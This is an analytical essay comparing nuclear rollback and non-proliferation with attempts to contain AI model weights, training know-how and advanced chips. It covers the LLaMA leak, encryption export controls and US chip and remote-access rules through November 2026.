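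The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) also came into force that decade, in 1970, and a few years later the main exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict sales. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer in the roundtable, thinks it is difficult to separate the effect of American policy from such developments. Miller gets a similar result whether or not he takes NPT membership into account, which strengthens his case, but Fuhrmann suspects that some of the difference between periods that Miller attributes to sanctions may still be due to the treaty. It seems safe to say that the threat of sanctions prevented some programmes, but the number can only be estimated.

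The few programmes that sanctions stopped are consistent with this account. South Korea and Taiwan had begun their programmes before Congress acted, so they did not expect sanctions, and both relied heavily on the United States. Iraq and, for a time, Iran backed down when the penalties proved broader than they had expected. A late response is therefore most likely to work when the penalty is new to the target or harsher than it had assumed. Repeating a penalty that the target has already allowed for is unlikely to achieve much.

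This correction means that three in 22 is not the chance of reversing a typical programme, and does not prove that the same government is several times harder to compel than to deter. But an acquirer who went ahead despite a credible threat is probably determined, or well protected against pressure, and a state trying to reverse an existing programme has to deal with that acquirer rather than the average one. Miller's finding about dependent states does not depend on the low success rate of reversal, because it concerns programmes that did not start. These are good reasons to act early, even without a reliable figure for how much easier prevention is than reversal.

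### States that gave up weapons

Reversal is more common than the sanctions record suggests. In *Never Say Never Again* (2002), Ariel Levite counted nearly twenty states that had turned back from a nuclear weapons effort since 1945. He included governments that had merely slowed a programme, some of which kept the means to resume it. Most of the states, including Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan, turned back before they had a weapon. Only South Africa has built its own bombs and then destroyed them.

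South Africa's disarmament is weak evidence that threats work, though it is often treated as the model case. According to Pauly, Western governments were punishing the country for apartheid while also pressing it over nuclear weapons. Its leaders concluded that yielding on the weapons would bring no relief from sanctions, and they went on to build a secret arsenal. Pauly attributes the later dismantling to the white government's unwillingness to leave nuclear weapons to a Black-majority successor. Even then, the government tried to hide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, that the weapons had ever existed.

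When Ukraine became independent in 1991, it had roughly 1,900 Soviet strategic warheads on its territory, although Moscow kept the means of launching them. Ukraine agreed in 1994 to send them to Russia. In return it received fuel for its power stations, American help with dismantling, and written assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. The last warheads left in 1996. Bell (2023) lists Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan among the successes of American persuasion. But Ukraine could not readily use the weapons, so giving them up was easier than it would be for a state with full control of its arsenal. Russia broke its assurance when it took Crimea in 2014.

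Libya came closest to yielding to pressure. Muammar Qaddafi agreed to abandon his nuclear programme in December 2003, nine months after the invasion of Iraq. Pauly thinks it is too simple to conclude, as many people did, that the invasion frightened him into it. The invasion also strengthened Qaddafi's suspicion that the Americans and British meant to disarm him and attack anyway, so he asked for assurances. The two governments kept opponents of a deal out of the talks. They also showed Libya what they had learned by infiltrating the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, so Qaddafi knew a confession would tell them little new. In 2011, American and British aircraft helped to overthrow him.

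Iraq had already shown that a state can give up its weapons without convincing anyone that it has. After the 1991 Gulf War it destroyed its programme and let inspectors in, but it admitted only what it thought foreign governments already knew. Its leaders decided during the 1990s that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". The United States invaded in 2003 to remove weapons that Iraq no longer had.

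### Strikes, sabotage and Iran

A state that can't persuade an acquirer to give up a capability may try to destroy it. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a reactor that Iraq had bought from France and had not yet started up. The raid wrecked the reactor, but scholars disagree about whether it set back Iraq's effort to build a bomb. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) argues that it turned a hesitant effort into a secret and much more determined one. Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann's *Attacking the Atom* (2011), which compares attacks on nuclear facilities, argues that an attack has a real chance of delaying a programme when it hits a facility the programme can't do without.

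The two views are compatible, since a raid can destroy a reactor and also make its owner want a bomb more. The Gulf War interrupted the secret programme, so we don't know how it would have ended. Hendrycks and colleagues propose sabotaging AI projects, and the outcome of that would be uncertain in the same way.

Iran offers the longest record, because its opponents have tried almost every method there. It scaled back its weapons work in 2003, just after American troops invaded Iraq, when the threat of force was most credible. Pauly counts this as a partial concession, since Iran kept its nuclear programme and moved to work it could more easily deny. In 2009 and 2010, the Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged about a thousand uranium-enriching centrifuges at the Natanz plant. Iran replaced them and went on expanding its enrichment.

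The 2015 nuclear agreement achieved more. Iran accepted closer inspection and agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, far below the roughly 90 per cent needed for a bomb. In exchange, the other parties lifted sanctions. In Pauly's account, the Obama administration made clear that it was bargaining only over the nuclear programme, not over missiles or foreign policy. He also notes that Iran negotiated only after the danger of an Israeli strike had receded, which is hard to explain if threats alone drive concessions. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran gradually abandoned its limits. According to Infobae's *La agencia atómica de la ONU instó a Irán a permitir el* (2026), by June 2025 Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for up to ten weapons if enriched further.

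Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that they destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. But Iran has not said what happened to the uranium, and it has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*, writes that Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June. Inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing began. By November 2026, the IAEA had still not seen the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

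A second and longer war began when the United States and Israel struck Iran on 28 February 2026. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) describes a June memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. Yeni Safak's *Iran and US exchange messages via Qatar and Pakistan, envoy says* reports that the memorandum later collapsed, partly over shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. An issue other than weapons, apartheid, had also complicated the pressure on South Africa.

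Positions had hardened by the end of the year. In November, International Business Times' *Iran says its enriched uranium will stay in the country* (2026) reported that Iran had ruled out sending its uranium abroad. On 1 December President Trump said he no longer wanted an agreement and would keep up the naval blockade of Iran's ports for as long as necessary, according to CBS News' *Iran vows to break stalemate in 9-month war*. India TV's *Trump rules out deal with Iran* reported that Iran's foreign ministry refused to discuss the nuclear programme until the war and the blockade had ended. Three days later Iran's president said his country was ready for dialogue, while Trump said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes, according to The American Conservative's *Iran War Day 280*.

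The strikes on Iran clearly reversed part of its nuclear programme, because it lost its known working enrichment plants. It is much less certain whether they left Iran further from a bomb. Enrichment halls are large and fixed in place, but Iran could have moved its enriched uranium, and international inspectors have lost track of it.

### What rollback depended on

Where rollback worked, the state gave up things that others could count. Ukraine sent its warheads out by train, and Libya's centrifuges left by air and sea. In South Africa, inspectors could compare the stock of enriched uranium with the operating records of the plant that had made it. Mistakes were possible, but the inspectors knew how much uranium to look for and had a way to notice if some was missing. They couldn't check copied model weights like this, because deleting one file doesn't show that no other copies exist.

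Inspectors also needed regular access. Before June 2025 they visited Iranian sites almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, so the agency can still put the missing highly enriched uranium at 440.9 kilograms. It now says it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted some of its declared material. Access depends on the host's consent, and force makes consent harder to get. Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military attacks, and argues that it need not accept full monitoring while under threat. An American offer of $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work gave Iran another reason to treat inspectors as possible spies.

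The acquirers that struck bargains also expected something in return. Miller's book argues that inducements work less well than sanctions, but Andrew Coe doubts this in the roundtable. He reasons that an inducement raises the value of stopping just as a sanction lowers the value of going on, so both should work if they are large enough and credible. He thinks American offers to France and Pakistan failed because both countries expected the benefits whether or not they stopped. Rupal Mehta's *Delaying Doomsday* (2020) finds that rewards are most persuasive when backed by the threat of force.

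An offer must therefore lapse if the acquirer keeps the capability, and the punishment must end if it gives the capability up. The United States has a poor record of ending punishment. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, says the United States punished Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya even after they had taken steps to limit their nuclear programmes. Pauly recommends attaching a separate penalty to each demand, so that a state that meets one demand gets some relief even if it resists the others. He also advises governments to restrain allies or legislators who might continue the punishment anyway, which means reaching agreement at home before making the demand.

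## How copyable software differs from other weapons

Rollback in Ukraine and Libya meant moving objects out of the country, so Ukraine no longer had the warheads once it had sent them to Russia. Someone who returns a file, however, can keep a copy that works just as well.

The table compares six things a hostile actor might acquire. A software exploit is a program or technique that takes advantage of a flaw in other software.

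| | Countable? | Does the giver lose it? | Verifiable return? | Does it age? | Scarce thing it needs in order to work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | Yes, within measurement error | Yes | Largely, with good records and access | Hardly at all | A weapon design and people who can build it |
| Missiles | Yes | Yes | Yes, and inspectors can watch their destruction | Over decades, as fuel and parts deteriorate | Launchers, warheads and trained crews |
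| AI chips | Yes, if someone registers them from the factory onwards | Yes | Yes for registered chips, poorly for lost ones | Over several years, as better chips appear | Electricity, networks and engineers |
| Software exploits | No | No, but using one may reveal it | No | Suddenly, when the flaw is repaired | Targets that still have the flaw |
| Model weights | No | No | No | The file does not decay, but better models overtake it | Chips to run it |
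| Know-how | No | No, unless the people leave | No | Over weeks or years, as others discover it or it falls out of use | Compute, data and engineers |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that chips, like nuclear material, are expensive, countable and made by a concentrated industry, but give off no radiation for a border guard to detect. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), fewer than 20 facilities fabricate the most advanced chips, so inspectors could track new chips from the factory. But millions of older chips are already in use without a central register, and a lost chip is hard to tell from other computer equipment.

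Exploits resemble model weights more than physical weapons do, since anyone who has either can copy it. But when a software company repairs a flaw, as Microsoft did with the one the EternalBlue exploit used, all copies of the exploit stop working on repaired machines. A model's developer has no similar way to disable copies it does not control.

Weights lose value more gradually. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites research on language models from 2012 to 2023 in which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a two-year-old model with an eighth of its original training compute, so stolen weights would save the developer much less than when the model was new. The rate is very uncertain, and *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives estimates ranging from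 threefold to sixtyfold a year.

### Why a returned file proves nothing

Nuclear inspectors take the amount of material a plant held at the start of a period, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with what they measure. If a plant begins with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships 150, it should hold 550. If the inspectors find 540, the operator has to explain the missing ten kilograms, which is more than the eight the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb.

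Measurement error limits this method. A large reprocessing plant may handle 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, and an error of one per cent would be 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also use cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. As *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes, inspectors can count centrifuges, measure isotopes and detect traces of material without being able to build a bomb. A test of an AI system, by contrast, can show that it has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one.

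Inspectors can track plutonium by accounting because any that leaves one place must be somewhere else. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so inspectors have no fixed total to check against.

Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, compare an encrypted file with a locked safe. Someone who returns the safe unopened cannot read its contents even if the key later becomes public, but someone who returns an encrypted file may have kept a copy that the key will open. Copying ordinary data also leaves the original unchanged, so a server cannot prove that it did not keep a secret backup (*Proving Erasure*, 2019).

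There are two partial exceptions. In the first, a verifier who knows exactly how much memory a device has can fill all of it with random data and ask for the data back. To answer correctly, the device must have overwritten whatever it held before. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) describes such proofs as a limited form of deletion that depends on bounded memory. Bounded memory may be a fair assumption for a small sensor, but a state can keep a copy on another hard drive.

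The other exception uses quantum physics. Nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, so Broadbent and Islam designed a scheme in which the holder measures the encrypted message in a way that destroys it, then sends the result as proof of deletion. The sender has to encode the message in quantum form from the start, and the holder must give the proof before receiving the key. The scheme therefore doesn't help with stolen weights, which are ordinary data that the thief may already have used. Cryptographers have since improved these schemes, but *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (2026) still calls certified deletion impossible for ordinary information.

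Inspectors might still find a copy on a server or learn of one from an employee. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, suggests that a developer could train its model to respond to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on any suspicious public service. But none of these methods can prove that a state has no copies left. Barnett likewise notes that even a state that had deleted every copy might be unable to convince others.

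Even a state with a perfect record would face the disbelief that Iraq met if it said it had deleted its model weights, so it has little reason to delete a useful file. This weakens the kind of bargain that rollback has depended on.

Instead, a blocking state could ask for something it can check, such as access to the data centres where the acquirer runs its models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that inspectors can account for the use of large amounts of compute less intrusively than they can for other resources. Inspectors might then find out who is using the file on a large scale, though they would still not know who has a copy.

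### Copying is cheap, but use at scale is not

The largest models have a trillion or more weights. At 8 bits each, a trillion weights take up one terabyte, which is roughly the size Barnett gives for the leading open-weight models. A file that size would fit on a drive the size of a playing card, and a connection of one gigabit per second would copy it in about 2.2 hours.

To run the model at a useful speed, the holder has to keep all of it in the fast memory attached to the chips. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of this memory. Seven would provide 987 gigabytes, which is slightly too little, so the holder needs eight, a standard number for a single server. Eight provide 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves some room for the conversations in progress. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so this server has only about one per cent of the rented computing power that requires a licence under the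 November 2026 rule. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits would reduce the number of chips needed to four, with some loss of quality.

According to Barnett, training the same model might have taken 10,000 or 100,000 chips. Controls that make training difficult may therefore do nothing to stop a thief from running the finished model.

Running a model for a modest job is also cheap. According to 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, running a language model around the time of GPT-4 usually cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens, the fragments of words that models process. At that rate, a million answers of 1,000 tokens each would have cost less than $5,000, while training GPT-4 cost an estimated $78 million.

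The holder needs many more chips to supply a whole economy or army. Suppose one eight-chip server produces 5,000 tokens a second and each user needs 25 tokens a second. (Both numbers are invented, and real ones vary greatly with the model and the task.) The server can then support 200 people at once. A million simultaneous users would need 5,000 servers, or 40,000 chips, however many copies of the file the holder had. That is within Barnett's range for training a frontier model.

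In a post he describes as hastily written, Banerjee doubts for this reason that a country like Russia could make money by selling access to a stolen model. It would lack the chips and the economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices. He also thinks the file would be worth little if free open-weight models were only a couple of months behind. But his argument is about profit. An intelligence agency searching a rival's software for flaws can accept running a model inefficiently, and a criminal group may need only one server for a few weeks.

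Scarce chips limit how much a great power can do with a copied model, but they give little protection against a small group with a narrow purpose. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports a similar worry about treating chips as AI's equivalent of uranium. Once a developer has released a model's weights, limits on hardware may no longer contain it, and nuclear weapons have no direct parallel to such a release.

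### Encryption and the printed book

The United States has tried before to keep copyable software from foreigners. For most of the 1990s, its export rules classed strong encryption software as a munition, alongside tanks and missiles. Companies needed a licence to sell it abroad, and officials readily approved only weak versions, typically with 40-bit keys. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and 40 bits allow about a trillion possible keys, few enough for a computer to try them all. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, took eight days to break a message protected by the export version of Netscape's web browser, using about 120 workstations.

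Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, had already made the controls seem easy to evade. In 1991 he wrote PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption. Others put it on the internet, and it soon spread abroad. US customs officials investigated Zimmermann for about three years, but prosecutors closed the case in 1996 without charging him. A conviction could have punished him and perhaps deterred others, but by then it could not have recalled the copies that had spread abroad.

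The rules also treated the same code differently depending on whether it was on paper. In 1994 the State Department let a cryptography textbook leave the country but refused the engineer Phil Karn permission to export a disk with code from the book. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code, the program's human-readable text, as a book. Two years later, volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of printed pages of a newer version, corrected the errors and released a working program. Foreign users had been running PGP for years, so the scanned version gave them little new capability, but it was one that nobody had exported illegally.

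Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who wanted to publish an encryption program, challenged US export controls in court. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code was speech protected by the First Amendment, and a panel of appeal judges agreed in 1999. The appeal court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules first, so the courts never settled the question. The question has come up again with AI. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, from NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, cites a comment that AI companies may rely on Bernstein's case to resist export controls on weights, as well as an article that denies any general right to distribute them. The comparison is open to doubt because people can read source code and discuss its ideas, but can understand almost nothing by reading a trillion learned numbers.

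The United States loosened the controls in stages. In 1996 President Clinton took most commercial encryption off the munitions list and put the Commerce Department in charge of its export. In January 2000 the department allowed companies to export strong retail encryption to most countries after a review, and let programmers publish source code online if they notified the government. American companies had complained for years that they were losing sales to foreign competitors who faced no such limits. Foreign expertise had also undermined the policy, because from 1992 PGP relied on a cipher designed in Switzerland.

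The export controls did not stop anyone who went looking for strong encryption, but they did affect the many people who use whatever comes with their browser. For years, the version these people got abroad had weak encryption, which probably made some foreign communications easier for American agencies to read. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using the old export-grade keys, which developers had never fully removed, so the policy was still harming American users 15 years after it ended.

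PGP differed from a frontier model in ways that favour today's controls. It ran on an ordinary home computer, and capable foreign programmers could have written something similar from published mathematics. A frontier model needs much more hardware, and a rival who reads about how it works still lacks the weights produced by months of training. Printing the model to smuggle it abroad would also fail, because a one-terabyte file written in hexadecimal (two characters per byte) would fill more than 600 million pages at 3,000 characters a page. But a smuggler would have no reason to print it, since the internet is now far faster than when it carried PGP abroad.

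### The LLaMA leak

The leak of Meta's LLaMA in 2023 is a closer precedent because it involved copying model weights. Meta had offered the weights to approved researchers for non-commercial use. On 3 March, a week after Meta announced the model, a user of the forum 4chan posted a link for downloading them through BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also pass it on to others. Someone then proposed adding the link to Meta's public code page.

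Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted the weights or tools for downloading them. Such requests can make a file harder to find, but they cannot remove it from the computers of people who already have it. Because the weights were shared over BitTorrent, those people were also the distributors.

The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion parameters, or 130 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so running it took expensive equipment. The smallest had about 7 billion. A week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published a program that shrank the smallest model to about 4 gigabytes by rounding its parameters to 4 bits. People could then run it on a laptop without instruction from Meta.

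Others improved the models just as quickly. In March, researchers at Stanford University trained one of them further on answers from an OpenAI model and called the result Alpaca. This cost less than $600, according to the Centre for Future Generations. The researchers took Alpaca offline over safety concerns, but the instructions for recreating it remained available. Alpaca combined two channels of transfer, weights from Meta and training material from OpenAI's model, and Meta could not have prevented the second by guarding its own files.

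In July 2023 Meta published the weights of a better model, Llama 2, for anyone to download and for most companies to use commercially. That made the leaked models less important, so the episode does not show what a determined government campaign against the copies could have achieved. It is also weak evidence about danger, because the models were limited and the Centre for Future Generations, writing in 2024 or later, knew of no major incident. The leak does show how little time there was to act, since people were running a model from the same family on laptops two weeks after the controlled release.

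### What a thief still has to learn

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli give a reason to worry less about theft. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), they argue that weapons have become so complex that copying them is harder than it used to be, despite globalisation and easier communication. They therefore reject the common view that a rising state can cheaply copy what a leading state has paid to invent. They compare Germany's naval race with Britain before the First World War with China's attempt to match American stealth fighters. China had far better access to foreign technology than Germany did, through trade, investment and espionage, yet it had more trouble catching up.

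Weapons are hard to copy partly because making them takes tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and seldom write down. *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (The Washington Post, 2019) gives an example. In the 1990s the US Navy began refurbishing its Trident missile warheads and needed Fogbank, a secret material that American workers had made in the 1980s. Those workers had retired or moved on, and the records were so inadequate that stealing them would hardly have enabled a foreign spy to make Fogbank. Reproducing the material took the United States more than a decade and cost $69 million.

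The rest of the difficulty is industrial and organisational. The Soviet Union obtained designs for the Concorde airliner but lacked the metallurgy to reproduce it. *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (2019), an interview with Gady, lists mistakes that can ruin a modern weapon, including leaving impurities in a turbine blade and rinsing a weld with the wrong water. The knowledge needed to avoid such mistakes is spread across many people, so abducting one engineer would not be enough.

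The Gillis' argument has limits even for conventional weapons. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) objected that much of the technology whose spread worries governments, such as cruise missiles, is much easier to master than a stealth fighter. The Gillis gave China's unreliable jet engines as a leading example, but China has since fitted its J-20 stealth fighter with engines made at home. This fits their claim that catching up takes long experience, but it also shows that countries can catch up after a long delay.

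The argument mostly fails for model weights at the point where it is strongest for aircraft, which is manufacturing. A thief with blueprints still has to build the weapon and could make a mistake at every weld, whereas stolen weights are already the finished product. The copy is bit-for-bit identical to the original, and a simple calculation on both files can confirm this. The weights also already incorporate the skill of the people who trained the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a stolen weights file as an immediate, deployable capability that needs no further research.

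A stolen closed model may work less well at first than it did for its owner. The thief may lack the software that the developer uses to run it efficiently and the tools that let the model search files or operate other programs, though competent engineers can probably write substitutes. The thief also won't receive the developer's future corrections, so it has to maintain the model without them.

More of the Gillis' argument applies to military use. A model that summarises intelligence reports needs access to those reports, officers who know when to distrust it, and secure computers where the officers work. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* says that the Chinese military already uses American open models. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool, ChatBIT, from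 a relatively small Llama model, with 13 billion parameters, and only about 100,000 records of military dialogue. This shows access and interest, but not that commanders rely on the tool. IDSA's *Generative AI and Military Applications*, from an Indian defence institute, cites reports that Chinese forces have used DeepSeek's models in hospitals and soldier training, where mistakes do less damage than in combat.

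The difficulty of integrating new technology gives less protection against a terrorist group, which has no army to reorganise. The group still needs tacit knowledge if its plan involves physical work, because a model's written instructions don't give a novice the manual skill needed in a laboratory. How much of that gap a better model can close by coaching the novice may change with each generation of models.

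The Gillis' argument applies most fully to building the next model, because a thief also needs know-how that the weights don't contain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that using this know-how takes compute, data and engineers. But some of it is easier to put into words than the know-how behind a jet engine. Participants in their workshop thought that even some of the most important ideas in AI were short enough to leak in a conversation at a party.

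Know-how therefore helps some acquirers much more than others. The Gillis found that stolen information is most useful to a country that is "almost there," with only one or a few problems left to solve. China's leading AI companies are closer to that position than its engine makers were in 2019, so a stolen training method could be more useful to them than a model they may soon match. A small state without large computing clusters could do little with the method.

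This distinction could weaken if a stolen model can itself do AI research, because the thief might use it to work out the methods that the weights file does not contain. Barnett regards such models as especially hard to contain because they could produce better training methods just by running, without a large training cluster. The thief would still need chips to test and train a successor, but the shortage of experienced researchers would be less of an obstacle.

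## Blocking chips and rented computing power

Chips are the easiest channel to control, and an acquirer also needs them to use a copied model widely. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, mostly by setting numerical limits on what companies may sell without a licence. Manufacturers can design chips to stay within those limits.

### Chips designed to fit the limits

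US rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP). According to the National Law Review, TPP is twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions a second, times the number of bits in each operation. A multiply-accumulate counts as two operations because it multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulates a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.75 × 16, or 15,832. Its TPP is the same on 8-bit numbers, because the chip works twice as fast but each operation has half as many bits.

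Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China only if it scored at least 4,800 on an early version of TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and had a link speed of exactly 600. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which calculated just as fast but had a link speed of 400. The H800 was a version of the H100 with a similarly reduced link speed. A slower link makes it harder to train one model on thousands of chips, but engineers can partly make up for it by reducing the amount of data the chips exchange. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

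Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022) called significant changes within months "virtually guaranteed", but the revision came a year later, in October 2023. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, it replaced the link speed test with a test of performance density (TPP divided by chip area). It also extended licensing to 43 countries, to stop buyers from routing chips through third countries. Exporters now needed licences for the A800 and H800, and had to give BIS advance notice for a lower tier of chips, those with a TPP of at least 2,400 or with a lower TPP but high density.

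Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, which was 1.3 per cent below the lower tier and 15 per cent of the H100's score. But TPP does not measure memory, and the H20 could read its memory at 4,000 gigabytes a second, faster than the original H100. When a model answers users, the chip often spends more time fetching weights from memory than calculating. The H20 was therefore poor for training but good for running finished models.

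| Rule | Main limits | Chip | The chip's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Link of 600 GB/s, with a score of 4,800 | A800 | 400 GB/s; 4,992 |
| October 2023 | TPP of 2,400 | H20 | 2,368 |
| January 2026 | TPP of 21,000 and memory speed of 6,500 GB/s | H200 | 15,832; 4,800 GB/s |
| January 2026 | The same | AMD MI325X | 20,919; 6,000 GB/s |

The later changes came more from politics than from engineering. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The administration relented in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 for a 25 per cent fee. The next month BIS issued a rule that replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips below the limits in the table, according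 to the law firm Pillsbury. The new ceiling is less than half a per cent above the MI325X, so this time officials seem to have set the limit to suit the chip.

The H200 has nearly seven times the H20's total processing performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security set security requirements for exports to China, announced in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), and capped each product's sales there at half the volume sold to American customers. In February 2026 Nvidia said it had not yet earned any revenue from the H200 in China and did not know whether Beijing would let the chips in.

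These sales did not evade the rules. Each limit left Chinese buyers with a worse chip than American buyers could get, but it covered only the features that officials chose to measure, and Nvidia was free to improve the rest. The limits on individual chips also did not restrict how many chips a company could buy or what computing power it could rent.

### The November 2026 rule

Chinese companies had been renting computing power on a large scale for years. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast from January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was one of the largest cloud customers of Oracle and Google. He also said that Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and he attributed much of this growth to ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

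The Biden administration tried to deal with the problem by requiring licenses for chip exports worldwide. Its AI Diffusion Rule, published that same month, would have set quotas for many countries. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS did warn that renting out chips to train models for Chinese companies could be a sign of forbidden military use, but it left open whether ordinary commercial renting was lawful.

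The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know that it gives, or will give, Chinese or other restricted companies access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP", the combined TPP of all the chips. The National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s or H200s, or 334 of the newer B200s, exceed that limit. At eight chips per server, the 300 servers that Chinese engineers used in Malaysia in 2025 would hold 2,400 chips. If those were H100s, their aggregate TPP was about three times the limit.

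Operators have to count chips across "linked data centres", which are sites that share work over a network. They also have to keep counting after the chips arrive. If a data centre imports chips for permitted customers and later rents too many of them to a Chinese company, BIS treats this as a new transfer that needs its own licence, even though the chips haven't moved. Computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop, is exempt if the exporter reports it.

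Under a separate requirement, exporters now need a licence to send chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. This applies whoever the user is, unless the recipient is an American company or belongs to one, in which case exporters must file monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that exports to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence unless only approved companies take part.

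The rule tightens controls on rented computing power, but it also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on the weights of advanced closed models, which BIS had never enforced.

Reports give different dates for the rule because they refer to different steps. The Bureau of Industry and Security dated its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), 15 November. It filed the text for public inspection on 16 November, and the rule took effect when the Federal Register published it on 19 November, as Morrison Foerster confirm. Existing operators have 90 days from then to obtain a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) puts the deadline at 17 February 2027 and notes that operators must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it.

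### How far a cumulative cap stops slicing

The new cap is better designed to address gradual transfers than the limit it replaces. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer import 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, so a buyer could have kept adding chips by importing up to the limit every year. The new cap applies to all the access a data centre provides at one time, so an operator gains nothing by importing chips in small batches, spreading them over linked sites or waiting a year to change customers.

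The cap works less well when access is split among several customers or suppliers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds it unclear whether an operator must add together the access it gives to separate restricted companies. If not, an operator could rent 757 chips to each of 20 Chinese companies, or 15,140 in all. Even if it must, one Chinese company could rent 757 chips from each of 20 unconnected operators. That company would have the same total computing power, but it could not easily combine the chips to train one large model.

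Even a single rental just below the cap is useful. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million hours of H800 time. The H800 calculates as fast as the H100, so a rental of 757 H100s could do the same work in about five months. Running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, the same chips would need more than two years to perform the estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations used to train GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. The cap therefore slows a company training a frontier model but hardly affects one running experiments, adapting an open-weight model or serving a modest number of users.

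The limit also becomes less restrictive as developers learn to train models with less compute. If the need for compute keeps halving every eight months, BIS would have to lower the limit by seven-eighths within two years to keep its effect the same.

Evading the rule mostly means hiding who the customer is. A Chinese company could rent through a firm whose ownership it conceals, or pay an intermediary to train a model and deliver the result. An operator could also falsely report that a training job is for a recommender system. BIS foresaw some of this and requires exporters to find out how data centres check their customers, including customers who train or supply models for a Chinese company. If a data centre refuses to explain, BIS will presume that the exporter knows about forbidden use. Honest suppliers therefore have a strong reason to question their customers, but dishonest ones may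 just prepare more convincing answers.

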